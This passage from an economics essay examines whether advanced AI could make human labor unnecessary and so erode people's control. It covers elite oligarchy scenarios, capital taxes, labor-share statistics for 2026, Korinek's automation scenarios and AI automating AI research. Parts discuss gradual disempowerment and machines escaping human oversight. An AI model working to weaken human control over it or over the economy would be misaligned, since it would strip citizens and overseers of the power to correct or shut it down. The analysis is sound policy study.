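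Carvalho takes this idea to its worst conclusion in an essay with no formal model. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He assumes that AI matches people at mental work, that robots do the physical work, and that political and economic elites follow their own interests. According to research he cites, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, and supported public schools and health care because they needed skilled workers. AI would remove the need for skilled workers and, with good enough surveillance, much of the fear of riots and strikes.

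Carvalho's example is a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, uses the money to buy food and clothes, and pays taxes at several points. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would then grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would need no customers or employees, and there would be no sales or wages for a government to tax.

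People might also become less capable. Carvalho describes a student who reads that an AI now beats 85% of participants in coding competitions, up from 50%, and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the AI soon beats 95% of people without having improved. In his scenario, this feedback makes people unnecessary sooner than AI progress alone would, and democratic institutions collapse. Most people then live in poverty, or the elite lets them die.

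He also suggests that a few companies supplying most of a country's AI labor could withdraw it, much as a union withdraws human labor in a strike, and that the government might have to give them what they wanted.

The last step of the scenario is the weakest, because elites that no longer need people lose one reason to help them but don't gain a reason to harm them. If output grew tenfold, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take at most a tenth of it. Elites also compete with one another, and Carvalho says that citizens may have to rely on a sympathetic faction. But people would then be depending on kindness or luck, neither of which gives them any control.

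Simple arithmetic suggests that owners of capital usually wouldn't pay for a basic income, or block AI, just to keep people as customers. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul asks whether they would, since their profits would vanish without customers, in slides (2024) for an earlier version of *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), which considers whether AI could hurt owners too. Suppose owners give people 100, and people spend it all on goods that use 60 worth of land, energy and machine time. The owners get their 100 back, but they have used up 60 that they could have spent on themselves. As a group, they come out ahead only if the additional production teaches them something valuable. A single company has even less reason to pay, because its rivals would get most of the sales.

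### Owning the machines instead of working

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have power without working. They do little paid work, yet they own houses and shares, vote, and receive a large part of public spending. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and that higher Social Security payments can account for the entire fall. He considers the welfare state unaffordable in its present form but politically impossible to dismantle. This example is awkward for his argument because the people the welfare state protects mostly have no labor to withhold.

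The example of pensioners is limited because workers have aging parents and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to defend pensions. If nobody worked, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and nobody would have wages to support them.

Ownership could replace wages more fully than a pension does. The New Republic argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI should own the capital that replaced them. If all income went to capital, people would need to own 60% of capital to keep the 60% share of income they now earn by working. A public fund that took over 3% of the remaining private shares every year would own 26% of all shares after 10 years and 60% after 30. That would be fast enough if automation were gradual, but far too slow if most jobs disappeared within a decade.

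People can also own shares in companies without having any control over them. Carvalho imagines an investor who buys 51% of a company, which buys 51% of ten others, each of which buys 51% of ten more. The investor controls all of these companies, worth $300 billion in total, with a claim to only about 30% of the profits. The other shareholders are entitled to the rest but have no control. Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy someone controls, as well as market share. Citizens who each held a small stake in an AI-run economy could similarly receive a good income without having any say in how it was run.

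### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI will make ownership the main source of inequality. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who warned that capital owners would take a growing share of income. Many economists replied that returns fall when capital becomes plentiful, which stops that share from growing. According to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will prove him right about the future. They expect labor's share to fall to zero, and they call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme."

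Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 70 or 80%, but regards 100% as an extreme case. It would require people and machines to be perfect substitutes, or capital to keep growing forever. Capital can keep growing only if each additional machine earns more than savers demand, however many machines already exist. Albrecht argues that rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn 33% of its price a year.

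This objection is weaker than it looks, because obsolescence can make owners cautious about each purchase while the total amount of robot work keeps growing. If a $100,000 robot loses 30% of its value in a year because newer robots are cheaper, an equally good robot then costs $70,000. The first robot had to earn $33,000 a year, but the second has to earn only $23,100. If prices keep falling at that rate, a robot bought after five years has to earn about $5,500. But Albrecht is right that the economy could spend decades with a labor share well above zero.

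His case against the tax is stronger. If savers insist on the same after-tax return, a tax makes them invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover it. Workers then have less capital to work with, and wages fall.

The table shows how large the effect could be in a Cobb-Douglas economy where workers have no savings, capital doesn't wear out and the government gives workers all the revenue from a 20% tax on capital income. The results are for the long run, with wages before the tax set to 100.

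| | Capital share 30% | Capital share 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages after the tax | 91 | 59 |
| Tax revenue | 8 | 28 |
| Workers' total income | 99 | 87 |
| Owners' income before the tax | 43 | 233 |
| Owners' income after the tax | 31 | 111 |

With a capital share of 70%, the tax leaves workers 13% poorer, even though they get all the revenue. This supports Albrecht's claim that the features of AI that make capital grow quickly also make capital taxes bad for workers. But the owners' income falls by more than half, which brings it from 2.3 times the workers' income down to 1.3 times. If the danger is that owners become powerful enough to ignore everyone else, workers might reasonably accept a lower income to prevent it. If the labor share fell to zero, there would be no wages for the tax to reduce.

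The result also depends on savers refusing any lower return. Owners who save because they want power, or because they have no other use for the money, might keep investing despite the tax.

Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption and land as alternatives. A consumption tax would raise little from an owner, human or AI, who spends almost everything on more machines. If the owner earns 100 and consumes 5, a 50% tax on consumption raises only 2.5. A land tax would work better because owners can't move land abroad or reduce its supply. It would even reach Carvalho's self-sufficient family, because their robots need fields.

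### Could AI help its owners stay in charge?

Perhaps people don't need to understand an automated economy to stay in control of it. If AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their owners want, an owner can ask hers to protect her interests. Shareholders and politicians generally want to keep their power, so they would ask for this without needing to coordinate. An aligned AI adviser would warn them before they signed away something they couldn't get back. On this view, loss of control to machines is mainly a problem of misaligned AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't identify a separate problem.

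But owners who insist on staying in charge could lose ground to competitors who don't. How much they lose depends on whether keeping control reduces their wealth once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first hands everything over to its AI systems and grows by 20% a year. The second loses 10% of its wealth at the start while it makes sure that its systems are safe, and then grows just as fast. It keeps about 47% of the combined wealth from then on. If staying in charge instead means growing by 19% a year, with no initial loss, the second group's share falls to 40% after 50 years. If it means growing by 15% a year, the share falls to 11% over the same period.

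The loss might be small if owners only set goals, and even the group with 11% might be very rich and perfectly safe, as long as the other group can't take its property by force. But nobody knows how to confirm that a system much more capable than its owner is aligned, and owners might have to check every new version from scratch. To avoid falling behind, an owner might accept a new version that is only probably safe.

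Even if the objection is right, the people protected are those who own AI systems or give them orders. Everyone else could still lose their influence to other people. That wouldn't be an AI takeover, but someone who owned no shares and whose vote no longer mattered might notice little difference.

### Control without a labor share

A high labor share isn't enough to give people control. Nurses, teachers and performers could earn 40% of income while AI systems ran the army and the power plants for a ruler nobody could remove. A positive labor share isn't necessary either. People could keep control with a labor share of zero if machines did all the paid work, every citizen owned an equal share of the machines, and an elected government could switch them off.

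That country still needs people to make decisions, but it doesn't have to pay them much. Courts already rely on jurors, who do important work for little or no pay. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot from the whole population, as ancient Athens chose its councils, partly because expertise will matter less in government once AI can supply it. Legislators chosen this way could approve budgets, inspect the AI systems and order a shutdown without adding noticeably to the labor share.

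The powerful in the country have no reason to leave these arrangements alone. A government that depends on workers has to respect some of their wishes even if it despises them. A government that doesn't depend on them respects their property and votes only as long as the law binds it, which requires the machines that enforce the law to obey the citizens as well as the ruler. People would have to win ownership and the power to shut the machines down while governments and companies still needed their work, because they would have little to offer in exchange by the time the labor share reached zero.

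## Which model the measured economy resembles

The American economy of 2026 looks most like the task model, in which machines keep taking over work but production still stops without people. AI research is the part of the economy changing fastest, but official statistics barely show that change. The labor share has fallen to a record low, though the recent fall has had more to do with prices than with machines replacing people.

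### A record low

American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second-quarter share even lower, at 52.8%, so the Bureau has presumably revised that figure upward since.

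The Bureau counts wages, salaries, benefits and employers' contributions as workers' income. It can't observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for her own work, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, and the remaining businesses produce about 76% of GDP.

Other measures of the labor share give different levels. Wages and benefits made up only 49.6% of all domestic income in the same quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). That measure excludes what the self-employed earn from their work. Economists who model AI often start from a conventional figure of 60%. A forecast of 50% could therefore mean a large fall or almost no change, depending on the measure.

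The Bureau's figures also help explain the latest fall. In the year to the second quarter, output per hour in the business sector rose by 2.1% and the price of what businesses produce rose by 4.7%, so hourly pay would have had to rise by almost 7% to keep the labor share constant. It rose by only 3.5%, and the share fell by about 3%, or nearly two percentage points.

Output per hour grew at about its average rate since 1947, and hours worked rose by 0.4%. If machines had suddenly replaced many workers, output per hour should have jumped and hours should have fallen. Instead, businesses raised their prices faster than their labor costs rose. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the year. Elise Gould, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, told the Journal that labor's share is low mainly because workers lack the leverage to bid up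 their wages.

Higher profits can make workers look less necessary than they are. Suppose workers receive 53% of income, and 10 of the other 47 percentage points are pure profit, which companies earn because they face little competition. Labor then accounts for 53 of the 90 points paid for inputs, or 59%, so a 1% cut in working hours would reduce output by about 0.59% instead of 0.53%.

Equipment that wears out quickly has a similar effect, because the official labor share compares pay with gross output, which includes the replacement of old equipment. If workers are paid 53 of every 100 units of output, and 15 units only replace what has worn out, workers get 62% of the remaining 85. Buying more short-lived AI chips could lower an economy's official labor share without giving owners any more to spend.

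### Three scenarios for 2030

The labor share could fall much further if AI took over a large part of office work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out how far it could fall. They divide workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which makes up 62% of employment, and everyone else. In their model, AI can take over or assist only the cognitive group's tasks, and displaced workers need time to find other jobs.

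In each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how much of the work it does alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14% of the work people do and is used for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The table gives their results for the start of 2030. The last row is an addition that follows from their production function if machines can't do the remaining human tasks at all.

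| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that involves AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
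| Strike loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by 15 percentage points in a few years, but total labor income is about the same as it would have been without AI, because the economy is a third larger. Electricians and construction workers become scarcer relative to everything else, so they gain leverage while office workers lose it.

Machines taking over tasks accounts for about 11 points of the 15-point fall in the labor share. With the return on capital held at its old level, the paper's formula gives a labor share of about 49%. The other four points come from capital becoming scarce. Tasks are complements in this model, so when AI raises the demand for machines faster than the supply can grow, the owners of machines collect a larger share of income. If machines were easier to build, the labor share would be higher with the same amount of automation.

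A strike would still stop all production. Employers could respond by using AI for all the work it can do, which is half of people's work in the extreme scenario, but they would still have nobody to repair power lines or put up buildings. Even if AI did all cognitive work by itself, with the same savings per task and no shortage of capital, the formula would give a labor share of about 35% and a strike loss of 100%.

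But the scenarios can't show whether people will remain necessary, because they assume it. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, politics and rapid progress in robotics, and the robotics omission is largely why they stop at 2030. In the model, AI adds to research budgets only by making the economy larger, and new ideas don't help automate anything. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is therefore only 0.6% larger by 2030, a figure they call a likely lower bound. Any self-improvement by AI has to be included in the savings per task that they choose at the start.

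The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

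### How easily capital replaces labor

The best evidence on substitution is a review by Sebastian Gechert and three co-authors, *Measuring capital-labor substitution* (2022), which Trammell and Korinek rely on when they call labor and capital gross complements. Gechert and his co-authors collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one, but they arrived at 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and for methods that push the estimate up.

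Labor is essential whether the elasticity is 0.9 or 0.3, so a complete strike would stop all production. A partial strike would reduce output more at the lower elasticity. At a labor share of 53%, a strike by half of all workers would reduce output by 31% if the elasticity is 0.9 and by 39% if it is 0.3. A strike by nine tenths of workers would reduce it by 73% and 87%, respectively.

These estimates describe machines that existed before current AI systems, and they average over the whole economy. AI may be a very good substitute for a translator and no substitute at all for a plumber. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, but they acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. Within a single task, they treat people and machines as perfect substitutes once AI can do it. The economy-wide elasticity could therefore rise quickly if AI learned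 the tasks that now limit output, and nobody could predict that rise from past data.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for more general signs of an approaching growth explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers and software were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of the capital stock should all rise. Wages should also grow rapidly as long as the substitution is imperfect. Nordhaus found most of the signs missing and concluded that an explosion was not near.

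The newest figures are still mixed:

- **Productivity:** Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947.
- **Wages:** Hourly pay rose by only 1.0% more than consumer prices in the year to the third quarter of 2026.
- **Capital share:** It is at a record high in the Bureau's series, but higher profit margins can explain much of the latest rise.
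- **Information technology:** Spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, which Trammell and Korinek put at less than 2% of American GDP.

So there is little sign of an explosion so far. But these signs would appear only after AI had changed a large part of the economy, so their absence can't rule one out for the next few years.

### People still make the machines

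If capital could reproduce without people, the output of machines could rise while the hours people spend making them fell toward zero. In American factories, hours have risen along with output. Output of durable goods, which include machinery, vehicles and electronics, grew at an annual rate of 8.9% in the second quarter of 2026, and hours worked at 5.1%. Over the whole year, output rose by 3.6% and hours by 1.0%.

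Productivity in durable manufacturing rose by 2.5% over that year. At this rate, the human work needed for each unit of output would halve every 28 years. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole has grown by only 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, compared with an average of 2.1% since 1987.

These figures are imperfect for this purpose. Durable goods also include sofas and washing machines, and because the United States imports most of its advanced chips, the figures omit hours worked in Taiwanese chip factories.

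Other figures support the same conclusion. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, or roughly one for every thousand people of working age. Most of them do a narrow range of jobs, such as welding or moving parts. The number had grown by 9% in a year. At that rate it would double in about eight years, whereas the stock of Nvidia chips doubles in ten months. In *Chipping Away* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics expected the American chip industry, which makes AI hardware, to grow from about 345,000 workers to 460,000 by 2030, and warned that employers might fail to fill 67,000 of the new jobs.

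Data centers and power plants also need people to build and repair them. A boom in AI investment can therefore make AI systems more dependent on manual workers for a while, even as it funds research that could replace those workers. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, wages likewise rise fastest in the jobs AI can't do.

### AI research needs people less

The evidence on self-improving capital is much less reassuring, though most of it comes from the companies trying to build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and no outsider has confirmed the ratings.

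In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

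A project made up of many such tasks would depend on people even more. If half of the tasks need some help, and each task's need is independent of the others, only about 3% of five-task projects would be completed without human help. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the tasks the agents failed.

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are compatible, since an AI can lead a piece of work and still get stuck without its supervisor. They also fit the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that AI speeds up AI research by about three fifths of the amount needed for the acceleration to sustain itself. None of this shows that AI research could go on without people today. But the rise from less than 1% to 26% took only six months, and robot factories aren't changing that fast.

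Of the main models, the 2026 economy could most easily turn into the one where machines do the research and people still do the production. A strike at the AI companies would currently stop most of their research. If Anthropic's measure kept rising at roughly its recent pace, that could stop being true within a few years, while a strike by power plant and chip workers would remain about as damaging as it is now.

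### Why the labor share gives little warning

AI research could become fully automated without visibly changing the labor share. Suppose American companies spend $60 billion a year on it, a third of it on salaries. Those salaries would be about 0.07% of an economy that produces over $30 trillion a year. Even if machines took over all of this work and nobody who lost a job found another, the labor share would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest change the Bureau reports.

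Research of every kind makes up only about 3.5% of American GDP. If salaries are 60% of that, replacing every researcher with AI would lower the labor share by about two percentage points. The labor share fell by nearly that much in the year to mid-2026, when prices rose faster than pay.

The same problem makes it hard to tell from the labor share which scenario we are in. Putting the mid-2026 values for AI into Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a labor share of 59.8% in the modest scenario and 59.2% in the extreme one. The labor share in the business sector fell by about twice that difference between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Korinek and colleagues say the small effects on the labor market so far could mean either that AI will matter little or that a much larger change has just begun. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

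The labor share can also cause false alarms. Someone who saw it fall to 45%, as in the extreme scenario, might panic about office automation and miss the automation of AI research, which could do much more to make people unnecessary.

### Measures that would tell more

A better measure for self-replicating capital would be the human share of the work of making capital goods, traced through the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100, of which $10 goes to the workers who assemble it, $10 to the factory's owner, and $80 to parts. If workers throughout the parts' supply chain earn $40 of that $80, workers get 50% of the robot's price, though counting only the assembly workers would give 10%. Statistical agencies already have much of the data for this calculation, including for imports, though it is often several years old.

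That figure would still be a share of income, so it would have the same weaknesses as any labor share. It would also help to track the number of people AI systems depend on, as Cotra proposes, and to know how long it would take to train or build replacements for those people.

A company could also measure the strike loss itself on a small scale by letting its AI systems run a research project for a month without help from staff. The staff would still watch and be able to stop the systems, because unsupervised research agents could be dangerous. Comparing the month's progress with that of an ordinary month would show how much the research depends on people. Operators of power plants, chip factories and data centers could collect similar evidence without an experiment by recording how long each site runs before a person has to repair, adjust or replace something.

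For AI research, companies could report how often people step in, broken down by task length and difficulty and counting failed tasks too. They could also report how much each new model speeds up work on the next one, which Cunningham and colleagues could only estimate. Outside evaluators would have to check the figures, because a company might overstate its automation to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation.

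The Bureau published its first estimate for July to September on November 5, and industry data on supply chains take much longer. Anthropic's measure rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the company's research between February and August, so an annual survey could have missed the entire rise.
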